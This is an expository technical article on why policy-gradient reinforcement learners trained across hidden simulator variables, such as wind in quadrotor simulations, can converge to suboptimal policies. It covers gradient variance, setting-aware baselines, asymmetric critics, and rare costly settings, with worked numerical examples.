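# Why policy-gradient learners trained across unobserved environment variables can converge to suboptimal policies

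## Hidden environment variables and the averaged policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that improve a controller by trial and error. They adjust its numerical parameters in small steps, each in the direction that should raise its average score. Engineers usually run them in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, and vary the simulated conditions so that the controller will cope with unpredictable ones. This procedure sometimes settles on a controller that scores far below the best one available.

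For example, *GustPilot* (2026) trains a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) to fly through a single gate. Before each attempt, the simulator picks a new gate position, a new starting state for the drone and a new wind field, which it models as a turbulent jet from a fan. Some attempts have no wind. The drone's inputs don't include the wind settings, so it can detect the wind only through its effect on the drone's motion.

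Each attempt is an *episode*. The *policy* is the rule that chooses the drone's actions. It gives a probability for each possible action based on what the drone observes, and is usually a neural network with parameters φ. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount on later ones. The *simulator* is the program that computes how the drone and its surroundings respond to each action.

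*Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2019) defines an *environment variable*, θ, as a feature of the environment that affects the dynamics or the reward, that the policy does not observe, and that engineers can set in a simulator but not in the physical world. A *setting* is one value of θ. Besides wind, the paper gives the example of localisation errors, which can leave a robot much nearer to an obstacle than it should be. In its setup, the simulator draws θ from a known distribution p(θ) at the start of each episode, and the policy never conditions on it. Wind speed itself may still change during a flight. In *WAND* (2026), another quadrotor study, the simulator redraws the type of wind and its parameters at each reset, and most of the wind types then vary over time. Here θ stands for the type and the parameters.

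Paul and colleagues call a policy-gradient method *naïve* if it draws its settings from p(θ) and otherwise ignores them. They argue that such a method can learn slowly, or converge to a suboptimal policy, when θ has a large effect on the dynamics.

### The averaged objective and its gradient

Write R(θ, φ) for the expected return of the policy with parameters φ in setting θ. The *averaged objective* is

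J(φ) = E_{θ∼p(θ)} [ R(θ, φ) ].

If θ can take only the values θ₁, …, θ_L, this is a weighted sum, and so is its gradient with respect to φ, because p(θ) does not depend on the policy:

∇J(φ) = p(θ₁) ∇R(θ₁, φ) + … + p(θ_L) ∇R(θ_L, φ).

The averaged policy gradient weights each setting's gradient by that setting's probability. As an invented example, suppose that nine episodes in ten are calm and one in ten has a strong crosswind, and that the policy's only parameter, φ, is the angle in degrees at which the drone leans. The best lean is 0 in calm air and 10 in the crosswind, and the return is 100 minus the squared distance from the best lean. The gradient is then −2φ in calm air and 2(10 − φ) in the crosswind, and the weighted average is 2 − 2φ, which is zero at φ = 1. There the gradients are −2 in calm air and +18 in the crosswind, which cancel after weighting, at −1.8 and +1.8. A policy-gradient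 learner stops at this lean, although a lean of 0 would do better in calm air and a lean of 10 would do better in the crosswind.

### Estimating the gradient without observing θ

The learner cannot compute these gradients exactly, since it does not have the simulator's transition probabilities. It estimates them from sampled episodes, and the basic tool is the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. The probability of a whole episode τ, with states s and actions a, is a product:

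P(τ; φ) = p(θ) · p(s₀) · ∏_t π_φ(a_t | s_t) · P_θ(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

The identity ∇P = P ∇log P turns the gradient of J into an expectation, E[ G(τ) ∇log P(τ; φ) ], where G(τ) is the return. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy terms in that sum contain φ. The distribution of settings, the starting state and the dynamics all drop out. With m sampled episodes the estimate is

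ĝ = (1/m) Σ_i G(τ_i) Σ_t ∇log π_φ(a_t | s_t),

where the inner sum runs over the steps of episode i. In words, the update makes the actions of high-return episodes more likely, in proportion to the return.

Azizzadenesheli, Yue and Anandkumar (2018), in *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments*, carried out this derivation for problems where the policy receives only part of the state. The estimate remains unbiased, so its average over many batches equals the true gradient, and it converges to the true gradient as the batch grows. Baxter and Bartlett (2025) had already built a similar algorithm that needs no knowledge of the underlying state, in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, a conference paper from 2000 that was posted online again in 2025. They used it to find local optima, where no small change to the parameters improves the policy.

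So the update points in the right direction on average, even though θ is hidden. Convergence to a suboptimal policy must then come from noise in a finite batch, the shape of J, or the choice of J as the objective.

Practical methods reduce the noise by subtracting a *baseline*, a predicted return, from the observed return, so an episode counts as good only if it beats the prediction. The subtraction adds no bias because action probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. The usual baseline depends only on the observed state. Training in a simulator can also use a *setting-aware baseline*, which receives θ even though the policy does not. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) proved in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* that this baseline also leaves the gradient unbiased, provided that the hidden input does not depend on the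 states and actions.

Two widely used methods also limit how far one update can move the policy. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) caps the average divergence between the old and new policies' action probabilities. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) clips the ratio between these probabilities, so the learner gains nothing by moving the ratio past a bound. Neither limit involves θ, and both methods still aim to maximise the averaged objective.

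### Why a fixed hidden setting makes the problem partially observable

Standard reinforcement-learning theory assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state contains everything in the past that matters for the future. A hidden wind violates this assumption, because the same action from the same position and velocity will take the drone to different places in calm air and in a crosswind. Such a problem is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP.

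Because θ stays the same for the whole episode, a drone that drifted left a second ago will probably drift left again, so its history is informative. If the simulator redrew θ independently at every step, past motion would give no clue to the next value, and θ would amount to ordinary random noise in the dynamics. Mao and colleagues, whose examples include a simulated walker in random wind, make a related distinction. If the wind's next value depends only on its current one, the problem is an ordinary MDP when the policy observes the wind and a POMDP when it doesn't.

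Several lines of research have arrived at the same structure. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) studies problems in which a hidden variable, drawn once per episode, selects one MDP from a set. It lists earlier names for this model, such as hidden-model MDP and contextual MDP. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) derives the same structure from a learner's uncertainty after limited training. Because several environments fit the data, the learner must act as if one of them had been picked at random and kept fixed. The paper describes this as implicit partial observability.

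In a POMDP the best policy generally depends on the whole history of observations, as Baxter and Bartlett note. Many learners nevertheless train a *memoryless policy*, which acts only on the current observation. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues defend this restriction because finding the best history-dependent policy is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon, and so widely believed to have no efficient general solution, and can be undecidable over an infinite one. They also cite earlier results in which methods designed for MDPs produced arbitrarily bad returns on POMDPs. A designer can relax the restriction by treating recent observations as part of the current one, and the amount of history included determines which policies the learner can reach.

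### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation*, a common practice in robotics, means training a policy across many simulator settings so that it works on a system whose setting is unknown. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) reviews the field and writes its objective as the same average over settings as J. The review finds that most researchers draw the parameters once per episode, though this choice has no rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing them at every step would greatly increase the variance and typically require rebuilding the simulated scene each time.

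The scale of randomisation varies a good deal. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomised 95 parameters while training a robot arm to push a puck to a target. Each link's mass ranged from a quarter to four times its default value, and each joint's damping from a fifth to twenty times. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps thrust and inertia within ten per cent of nominal. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) extends the technique from robots to software agents that call external tools, replacing sensor noise and mismatched dynamics with noisy text and temporary interface errors.

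The designer chooses these ranges, and p(θ) can mean two things. For wind, it can describe how often each condition occurs, in which case J is the performance an operator would see over many flights. The joint friction of a particular robot has a single true value, so p(θ) expresses the designer's uncertainty about it, which Muratore and colleagues call the Bayesian perspective. In that second case, a policy can have a high J and still do badly on the one robot it is meant for.

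### Three meanings of "suboptimal"

Papers on this subject call a policy suboptimal in at least three senses:

- (a) Its J is below the highest J that any policy in the same class can reach.
- (b) It does poorly in a particular setting, although its J is high.
- (c) It does worse than a policy that received θ as an input could do.

They differ in the leaning drone example. The table gives the expected return of four policies. The last one needs θ as an input, so it is not a policy with a single fixed lean.

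| Lean (degrees) | Return in calm air | Return in crosswind | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 99 | 19 | 91 |
| 5 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 0 in calm air, 10 in crosswind | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A learner whose batches happened to contain no crosswind would settle at a lean of 0, with a J of 90. That is one point below the best J a fixed lean can achieve, a shortfall of kind (a). A lean of 1 achieves the best J but scores only 19 in the crosswind, which is kind (b). Moving from 1 to 5 would improve the crosswind return but lower J by 16 points, so a method that maximises J should not make that change. A designer who wants a lean of 5 needs a different objective.

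The nine points between 91 and 100 are a shortfall of kind (c), lost because the policy does not receive θ. A better optimiser cannot recover them while the lean stays fixed, but a sensor or a memory of how the drone has been drifting might. For any policy, the total gap to the last row is the shortfall of kind (a) plus these nine points, so a learner stuck at a lean of 0 is ten points short, one from (a) and nine from (c).

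Only (a) is a failure of optimisation, and published comparisons do not always isolate it. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) study a gap of kind (c), the difference in the real environment between the learned policy and the best policy for that environment. They assume that training has already found the global optimum of the average, so (a) is zero. They still construct a case where the gap grows in proportion to episode length, which is about as badly as any policy could do. In the experiments of Peng and colleagues, a memoryless network succeeded in 83 per cent of simulated trials and a network with memory in 91 per cent. Some of that difference may come from the ceiling on memoryless policies and some from poor optimisation below the ceiling, but we cannot tell how much comes from each using the two success rates alone.

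Paul and colleagues' claim concerns (a), and their experiments allow a direct check because they compared training methods on the same objective with the same kind of network. In one task, a simulated running robot had a target speed of 2 in 98 per cent of episodes and a target speed of 4, with a large bonus, in the rest. Over ten runs, the naïve method reached a median expected return of 1,071, against 5,464 for their proposed method. The naïve learner's network could therefore represent a policy with a J of at least 5,464, about 4,390 points above its median result.

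## How a hidden variable adds noise to the gradient, and which part a better baseline removes

Even with a single simulator setting, the policy's random actions make the returns vary, so a gradient estimated from a finite batch contains some error. A hidden θ that changes between episodes makes the returns vary more. Paul and colleagues point out that this makes the error worse when a few rare settings have extreme returns.

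A baseline that receives θ removes part of the extra noise with little added effort. The rest arises because different values of θ require different changes to the policy, and no baseline affects it.

### Offset and disagreement

Suppose that a batch has N episodes, each with its own θ drawn independently from p(θ). The gradient estimate from one episode is

g = (G − b) S, with S = Σ_t ∇log π_φ(a_t | s_t),

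where G is the return, b is the baseline and S is the *score*. The batch estimate ĝ is the average of N such terms, and the law of total covariance splits its covariance in two:

Cov(ĝ) = (1/N) ( E[Cov(g | θ)] + Cov(E[g | θ]) ).

The term E[Cov(g | θ)] is the *within-setting noise*, the variation in g between episodes that share a setting, averaged over settings. Cov(E[g | θ]) is the *disagreement* between settings. Since E[g | θ] equals ∇R(θ, φ), the disagreement measures how far each setting's gradient is from the average over settings.

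The baseline affects only the within-setting noise. To see how, split the return minus the baseline:

G − b = (G − R) + (R − b), where R is short for R(θ, φ).

Here G − R is the amount by which the episode beat the policy's average in that setting. R − b is the *offset*, the gap between the setting's mean return and the baseline. Write c for the offset. The score averages to zero in every setting, so for a policy with one parameter

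Var(g | θ) = Var((G − R) S | θ) + c² E[S² | θ] + 2c E[(G − R) S² | θ].

A baseline that does not take θ as input cannot match the mean return of every setting, so some offsets c will be large when the settings differ much in difficulty. This makes the c² term large for those settings. A baseline that takes θ as input and equals R(θ, φ) makes c zero, which removes both terms that contain c.

An unbiased baseline doesn't change disagreement, because it leaves E[g | θ] unchanged. Disagreement shrinks if the batch contains more settings, or if the designer uses *stratified sampling*, which fixes the number of episodes from each setting instead of leaving the mix to chance.

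In the leaning-drone example, the averaged gradient at a lean of 0 is +2, so the learner should lean slightly into the crosswind. Suppose the policy draws each episode's lean from a normal distribution with mean φ = 0 and a standard deviation of one degree. This randomness lowers the return by one point on average, so the mean return is 99 in calm air and −1 in the crosswind. A baseline equal to the overall mean, 89, is 10 points too low in calm air and 90 points too high in the crosswind. The learner therefore assigns a negative advantage to almost every crosswind episode, whatever the lean.

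| Variance of one episode's gradient estimate | Baseline of 89 in every setting | Setting-aware baseline |
|---|---|---|
| In calm air (90% of episodes) | 70 | 10 |
| In the crosswind (10% of episodes) | 9,270 | 810 |
| Within-setting noise (weighted average) | 990 | 90 |
| Disagreement | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 1,026 | 126 |

To reduce the batch's standard error to 1, half the true gradient, the learner needs 1,026 episodes with the single baseline and 126 with the setting-aware one. Putting exactly one crosswind episode in every ten would remove the noise caused by the settings having different gradients, reducing the 126 to 90. With the single baseline, the same stratification would only reduce 1,026 to 990, so it becomes worthwhile once the better baseline has removed the offset.

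Paul and colleagues tried a strict form of stratification. Where θ had a finite list of values, their "Enum" variant of the naïve method ran every setting and summed the gradients, weighted by probability. The mix of settings was no longer random, so disagreement between the settings' gradients added no noise. They report that this variant still could not match their own method, which suggests that random variation in the mix was not the only obstacle in their tasks.

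### Why the extra input adds no bias

The proof by Mao and colleagues that a setting-aware baseline leaves the gradient unbiased takes only a few lines. Let o be the policy's observation and b(o, θ) the baseline. The baseline's contribution to the expected gradient at any step is

E[ b(o, θ) ∇log π_φ(a | o) ]
= Σ_{o,θ} P(o, θ) b(o, θ) Σ_a π_φ(a | o) ∇log π_φ(a | o)
= Σ_{o,θ} P(o, θ) b(o, θ) ∇ Σ_a π_φ(a | o)
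= Σ_{o,θ} P(o, θ) b(o, θ) ∇1 = 0.

The step from the expectation to the sums requires the action to be independent of θ given the observation, so that P(a | o, θ) = π_φ(a | o). This holds if the simulator fixes θ before the episode and the policy never receives it. For a policy with memory, o stands for everything the policy remembers.

The condition rules out inputs that depend on the action being evaluated. In the gate-flying task from *GustPilot*, a baseline can use the parameters of the wind jet, because the simulator chooses them before the attempt. It can't use a log of the forces that later acted on the drone, because those forces depend on where the drone flew, and therefore on the action. Subtracting a prediction based on them would remove some of the credit the action should receive.

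TRPO maximises a surrogate objective while limiting how much the policy can change. Mao and colleagues also proved that the baseline does not affect which new policy is best under this limit, because it adds a term to the objective that does not depend on the new policy.

The mean return is a convenient baseline but not quite the best one. The variance-minimising choice weights each action's expected return by the squared length of its score:

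b*(o, θ) = E_a[ ‖∇log π_φ(a | o)‖² Q(o, a, θ) ] / E_a[ ‖∇log π_φ(a | o)‖² ],

where Q is the expected return after taking action a. Mao and colleagues derived this formula and then used the plain mean in their experiments, because it is simpler. In the drone example the optimal baseline lowers the total variance from 126 to 122, so little is lost.

### A walker under random pushes

Mao and colleagues study a broader class of problems than those with a fixed hidden setting. In an *input-driven environment*, an outside process such as wind or incoming work produces a sequence of inputs z₀, z₁, z₂, … that affect the dynamics and rewards but are not affected by the learner. A fixed θ is the special case in which the input never changes. Their *input-dependent baseline* uses the whole future sequence, including values that had not yet occurred when the policy acted. This is possible because a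 simulator either has the sequence in advance or can record it and compute the baseline after the episode.

Their simplest example is a walker on a line. At each step it chooses to move forward (a = +1) or back (a = −1), and an independent random push z, equally likely to be +1 or −1, moves it as well. The reward is a + z, so the best policy is always to step forward. The policy initially picks each action with probability one half, and the score of an action is a/2. The average future reward is then zero from every position, so the standard value-function baseline is zero.

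Credit each action with the discounted rewards from its own step onwards. The gradient estimate is then

Σ_t (a_t / 2) Σ_{t'≥t} γ^{t'} (a_{t'} + z_{t'}).

The push at step t' appears t' + 1 times in this sum, multiplied each time by a different action that had no influence on it. These products are uncorrelated with each other and with the rest of the estimate, so their variances add up:

Σ_{t'} (t' + 1) γ^{2t'} Var(a) Var(z) / 4 = Var(a) Var(z) / (4(1 − γ²)²).

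At a discount factor γ of 0.99, the pushes contribute about 631 to the variance. The walker's own random actions contribute γ²/(4(1 − γ²)²), or about 619, so the pushes roughly double the total. A baseline conditioned on the pushes removes all of their contribution. Mao and colleagues note that the variance of the input, here the pushes, could be arbitrarily large and would then dominate the total.

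In this example, the baseline removes all the noise that the input added because the true gradient is the same for every input sequence. It is 50 whatever the pushes, since stepping forward is always better by the same amount.

Mao and colleagues did not work out the case of a push that stays fixed for the whole episode, which is closer to a hidden θ, but the same method covers it. Hold the baseline at zero and let z be +1 throughout half of the episodes and −1 throughout the others. The part of the estimate that contains z becomes z Σ_t (a_t / 2) γ^t / (1 − γ), and its variance is

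1 / (4(1 − γ)²(1 − γ²)).

At γ = 0.99 this is about 125,600, or (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) = 199 times as much as before. Independent pushes partly cancel over an episode, but a constant push adds up, so one setting has a mean return of +100 and the other −100. Reducing the standard error to 10, a fifth of the true gradient, would take about 1,260 episodes, compared with seven for a baseline that receives the push as an input.

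The factor of 199 is somewhat pessimistic for a real learner. A value function that receives the walker's position could give a better baseline than zero, since a walker far to the right has probably had a forward push. But at the start of an episode no observation reveals the setting, and the returns of early actions include the most pushes.

### Load balancing, video and simulated robots

The same effect appears in a task where the best policy is known. Mao and colleagues simulated a load balancer that sends each incoming job to one of two identical servers. Jobs arrive at random times, and their sizes follow a Pareto distribution, with many small jobs and a few very large ones. The policy observes the two queue lengths, and the reward penalises the time jobs spend in the system. The optimal policy sends every job to the shorter queue.

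An advantage actor-critic learner (A2C, a standard policy-gradient method with a learned value function) struggled to find this rule, because bursts of large jobs lowered the return after good decisions and quiet spells raised it after bad ones. An input-dependent baseline reduced the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50 and raised the test reward by 33 per cent. Only the policy trained with this baseline came close to the optimal one, which switches sharply between servers where the queues are equal.

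Two harder tasks gave similar results. One had ten servers of different speeds, with 500 jobs in each episode. In the other, the policy chose the picture quality of a streamed video while the available bandwidth followed recordings from a mobile network. In both, standard A2C was unstable and did worse than the best hand-written rule. The input-dependent baselines raised A2C's test reward by 25 to 33 per cent, so that it did better than that rule.

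The researchers added random inputs to three robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: wind on a two-legged walker, floating tiles of varying buoyancy under a running robot, and a moving target for a seven-jointed arm. They trained with TRPO and tested on 100 input sequences not used in training. Rewards with the new baselines were from 25 per cent to three times better than with a standard one. With PPO, the gains ranged from 42 per cent to three and a half times.

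The environment variable was hidden to different degrees in these tasks. The walker had a force sensor and the arm could observe its target, so both policies received the current input but not later ones. The running robot could not observe the tiles' buoyancy, and the simulator sampled the tiles' properties at the start, so this task comes closest to a hidden θ. Mao and colleagues also tested the walker without its force sensor. Every method performed slightly worse, but the new baselines kept their advantage.

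The competing learners had the same policy network and objective, and their training and test inputs came from the same process, so a difference in test reward comes mainly from a failure of optimisation. The experiments do not show whether the standard learner had permanently stopped improving or would have caught up with much more data. This may not matter much in practice, because a designer has to stop training at some point.

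The baseline helped other training schemes too, including adversarial training, in which a second learner picks harmful disturbances.

*Variance Reduced Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning With Policy Gradient* (2024) later applied the idea to domain randomisation itself. It derives the optimal baseline that depends on both the state and the environment, then proposes a version that needs less computation, which divides the space of environments into regions and estimates one baseline for each. Settings in the same region can still differ in mean return, so some offset remains, but if the regions are well chosen, it is much smaller than with a single baseline. On six robot control tasks with randomised dynamics, the method learned faster than one with a standard baseline and consistently ended with a better policy.

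Reports of gains from elaborate baselines call for some caution. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) proposed baselines that depend on the action as well as the state, and suggested that extra information in a baseline could also help in partially observed tasks. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) found that learned action-dependent baselines did not reduce variance below that of a state-only baseline on common benchmarks. They also read the published code of several such papers and traced the reported gains to implementation details that differed from the methods described.

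The criticism does not apply directly to setting-aware baselines, which remove variation that comes from the environment. The walker calculation shows that this variation can far exceed all other variation. Mao and colleagues also measured the gradient's variance in the load-balancing task, so the evidence for that task does not rest on final reward alone. Still, Tucker and colleagues give a good reason to measure the variance before crediting a baseline with an improvement.

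### Learning the baseline in practice

The calculations above assume that the learner already has the right baseline. In practice it must fit one from data, which can fail. Mao and colleagues first tried a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which seems suited to a long series of inputs because it reads a sequence one value at a time. It did not improve the policy significantly over a standard baseline in either load balancing or the windy walker. A function of an entire future sequence has many inputs, so it takes a lot of training to learn.

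Two other designs worked, and both rely on repeating the same input sequence several times:

- *Ten value networks.* The simulator generates ten input sequences in advance, and training uses only those. Each sequence has its own value network, while all ten share one policy. No network has to read the sequence, because its identity is enough.
- *A meta-learned baseline.* The simulator generates a new sequence for each update and runs several episodes with it. A general value network takes a few training steps on half of these episodes, which adapts it to the sequence, and then supplies the baseline for the other half. The two halves then swap roles.

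The proof of unbiasedness requires the swap, because if an episode helped to fit its own baseline, the baseline would depend on that episode's actions. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, the meta-learned baseline eventually overtook the ten networks, which they attribute to its training on more input sequences.

Repeating settings has a cost that the decomposition makes visible. With M settings and k episodes in each, the covariance becomes

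Cov(ĝ) = (1/(Mk)) E[Cov(g | θ)] + (1/M) Cov(E[g | θ]).

The disagreement now shrinks only with the number of settings. For 1,000 episodes of the leaning drone with a perfect setting-aware baseline, the variance of the batch estimate is 0.126 if each episode uses a fresh draw, and 0.45 if there are 100 draws with ten episodes each. The second figure is still less than half of the 1.026 that the single baseline gives, but a good part of the benefit is lost. Repetition therefore helps most when settings differ in difficulty but the policy should change in the same way for all of them.

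A hidden setting that stays fixed is easier to handle than a long input sequence. If θ is a few numbers, such as a mass and a friction coefficient, the value network can take them as additional inputs and learn from every episode without repeating any setting. Paul and colleagues say that θ usually has few dimensions in practice. The LSTM's failure is therefore more relevant to a long sequence such as turbulent wind than to a fixed setting such as an unknown payload.

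### Critics that receive the hidden state

Many learners use their value function for more than a baseline. In an *actor-critic* method the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic, and the critic's prediction also stands in for rewards later in the episode. The learner judges an action by the temporal-difference error,

δ_t = r_t + γ V(next step) − V(current step).

Using δ reduces noise further, because it contains only one step of real reward. But a poor prediction of the next step's value can bias the gradient, whereas a poor baseline leaves it correct on average.

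*Asymmetric* actor-critic methods give the critic information from the simulator that the policy does not get. They are common in applied work, including plasma control in a tokamak fusion reactor. Early versions had little theory behind them, and Baisero and Amato showed in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) that a popular one is unsound. They compared critics that receive different inputs. Here, the history h is everything the policy has observed and done, and s is the simulator's full state.

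| Critic | Input | Value as an estimate of V(h) |
|---|---|---|
| History critic, V(h) | What the policy has observed and done | Correct by definition |
| State critic, V(s) | The simulator's state only | Generally biased, and may not be well defined if the policy has memory |
| History-state critic, V(h, s) | Both | Unbiased |

The simulator's state does not record what the policy has observed, so a state critic cannot account for it. For example, a robot at a fork in a corridor, with a reward down one branch, has a high expected return if it has already observed which branch is right. Otherwise, it must guess. The state is the same in both cases, so the critic predicts the same return. If the policy has memory, the probability of a given history in a given state also depends on how much time has passed, so V(s) has no fixed value unless the critic also receives the time. Without the time,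 the critic's target can keep shifting even though its training data are valid.

Memoryless policies avoid this second problem, but bias is still possible. In a small example from Baisero and Amato, the hidden environment variable is a state that is "good" or "bad" with equal probability and never changes during the episode. The good state always produces the observation "good", while the bad one produces "good" or "bad" at random. The policy repeats its observation as its action, and the action "good" earns a reward of 1.

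After a first observation of "good", the probability of the good state is 2/3. The state critic's value is 1/(1 − γ) in the good state and half that in the bad state, so its average is 5/(6(1 − γ)). The true value is (6 − γ)/(6(1 − γ)), which is 1/6 higher. The difference comes from the current step. Given the observation "good", the policy is certain to earn 1, but the state critic's value averages over the observations the policy could have received, which gives an expected reward of 5/6.

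The error disappears once the critic also receives the history h that the policy observed. Baisero and Amato prove that V(h, s), averaged over the states s consistent with h, equals V(h), and that the policy gradient theorem holds when the critic is V(h, s).

By this reasoning, a critic is unbiased if it receives everything that determines both the policy's future actions and the simulator's response. For a memoryless drone policy that observes position and velocity exactly, the critic needs only position, velocity and θ. If the sensors add random noise, the critic also needs the noisy readings. If the policy has memory, the critic also needs the contents of that memory. Giving the critic the clean simulator state *in place of* the policy's inputs can therefore bias it.

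The experiments covered eight navigation tasks that require gathering or remembering information, with 20 runs for each configuration of A2C. The state critic was competitive in one task. It failed completely in four and converged slowly to a suboptimal policy in two, and its performance collapsed partway through training in one. The history-state critic matched or beat the others in all eight.

The clearest results came from two versions of the Heaven-Hell task. The agent starts in a corridor with two exits, one with a reward of 1 and the other −1. Their positions are hidden and fixed for the episode, but the agent can walk to a "priest" who reveals them. Only the learner with the history-state critic solved the task. Its critic assigned a higher value to being at the fork if the agent had already visited the priest, which rewarded the detour. The state critic could not make this distinction,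 and the history critic never learned to, although it could have in principle.

Why the hidden state helps is still open to debate. Baisero and Amato conjecture that it acts as a ready-made summary of the history, so the critic doesn't have to learn one. They argue that it doesn't provide better values, since V(h) is already the value the gradient requires. If their conjecture is right, a random state consistent with the history would work as well as the true one.

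That may be right for a predicted value on its own, but it cannot be right for a baseline subtracted from an observed return. The return of a crosswind episode includes the crosswind's effect, and only a baseline conditioned on that crosswind can cancel it. A baseline computed for a randomly chosen wind would add noise. Conditioning on the hidden variable therefore seems to help in two ways, by cancelling offsets in the returns and by making the critic easier to learn. How much each matters will depend on how heavily the learner relies on observed returns.

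### Convergence theory for informed critics

In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) asked whether giving the critic access to the state provably improves learning. They compared two versions of the same algorithm, one whose critic has this access and one whose critic does not. In both, the policy acts on an *agent state*, a summary of the history such as the last few observations. A policy is memoryless if this summary is just the current observation.

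When a summary loses information, two histories that imply different things about the hidden state may lead to the same agent state, a problem called *aliasing*. For example, a drone that has drifted left and one that has flown straight may now have the same position and velocity. If the agent state holds only those, an uninformed critic predicts the same value for both drones. Each time it uses its own prediction for the next step, it mixes the expected returns of windy and calm episodes.

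The theory measures this loss by comparing two probability distributions over the hidden state: b_k, which uses the whole history up to step k, and b̂_k, which uses only the agent state. The distance between them is the total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the uninformed critic, the bound on the prediction error contains the term

ε_alias = (2/(1 − γ)) ‖ E[ Σ_k γ^{km} ‖b̂_{km} − b_{km}‖_TV ] ‖,

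where m is the number of real reward steps before the critic's own prediction takes over. The bound on the final policy's shortfall contains a similar sum, the *inference error*. For the informed critic, both terms are zero.

Some parts of the bounds shrink with training, such as the critic's sampling error, which falls with the fourth root of the number of updates. The aliasing and inference terms contain no such factor, so more data doesn't reduce them. A critic without θ can therefore settle on wrong values that keep biasing the policy's updates. Apart from noise, this is another possible route to a suboptimal policy. A larger m does shrink the aliasing term, which fits the intuition that real returns are safer than predictions when something is hidden.

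The result identifies a source of error but does not give a usable estimate of its size. It concerns upper bounds, which can be very loose, and a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller error. Suppose the drone's history soon reveals whether it is flying in the one-in-ten crosswind, while its current observation reveals nothing. The average distance between the two distributions is then 0.18, and at γ = 0.99 the inference error adds about 36 to a bound on a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

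Lambrechts and colleagues also assume linear critics and a fixed rule for updating the agent state, whereas practical systems use neural networks and often learn what to remember. They suggest that the analysis is still informative for such systems, because a network's memory is unreliable early in training and aliasing will occur. Their bounds hold on average, and they leave the variance of the critic's error for later work.

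One term may even grow with an informed critic. The algorithm fits the policy update to the critic's estimate of each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. An informed critic gives a different advantage in each hidden state, but the policy cannot respond to the difference, so this disagreement between settings leaves a larger residual in the fit.

The analysis also assumes that every policy reached during training visits, reasonably often, the situations that the best policy would visit. It weights critic error by how often each situation occurs, so a critic can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in a rare setting. Even a learner with a setting-aware baseline can therefore fail when the result depends on such a setting.

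## Why rare but costly settings drop out of training

In the leaning-drone example, the crosswind blows in one episode in ten, so a batch of 100 episodes will almost always include some crosswind. Many hazards are much less common. If a setting comes up once in 50 episodes, a small batch will usually not include it, and the update will depend only on the other settings. A setting-aware baseline doesn't help, because it only reduces the noise from episodes that the simulator has run.

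### Significant rare events

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) formally defined the problem in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. Their examples are a failed link in a computer network, a gust of wind that rolls a robot over, and sudden turmoil in a financial market. In their model, each state has a small probability of a rare event, and the agent's action affects neither whether the event happens nor where it leads. Otherwise, the next state depends on the current state and the action as usual. The states reachable only through a rare event count as a rare event set if the policy's value would be very different without them, which excludes events that are merely uncommon.

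*Contextual Policy Optimisation* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2018), an early version of the fingerprint paper, applied the idea to environment variables. It defines a *significant rare event* as a low-probability value of θ whose return is high or low enough to affect J significantly. Unlike in Frank and colleagues' model, the policy can partly influence the outcome. For example, a four-legged robot is more likely to damage its actuators when it runs fast, so the best policy balances the reward for speed against the risk of damage.

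Paul and colleagues argue that the naïve method is bound to fail on such a task because damage is rarely observed and carries a very large penalty. The gradient estimate therefore has extremely high variance, and damage may not appear in training at all.

### How often a batch misses the setting

If a setting has probability p and the simulator draws each episode's setting independently, a batch of N episodes will not include it with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.02 and N = 12, this is 78.5 per cent.

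| Probability of the setting | Missing from 12 episodes | Missing from 50 | Missing from 200 | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54.0% | 7.7% | under 0.1% | 59 |
| 2% | 78.5% | 36.4% | 1.8% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 98.8% | 95.1% | 81.9% | 2,995 |

The last column is close to 3/p, so a setting that is ten times rarer needs a batch about ten times larger.

A setting can be missing from most updates and still appear many times in training. If a setting occurs in 2 per cent of episodes, a thousand batches of 12 episodes would contain about 240 episodes of it, spread over about 215 batches. These 215 updates may or may not make up for the other 785.

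### A two-setting example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that the policy has one parameter, and that raising it slightly lowers the return in the common setting but raises it a great deal in the rare one. The gradient is −1 in the common setting and +100 in the rare one, which has a probability of 0.02. The true gradient of J is then

0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 100 = +1.02,

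so the learner should raise the parameter. The variance of a single episode's gradient is 0.02 × 0.98 × 101², or about 200, which gives a standard deviation of about 14. The learner needs about 190 episodes per batch before the noise falls to the size of the signal.

The example leaves out all noise within each setting. What remains is the disagreement between settings, which no baseline can reduce.

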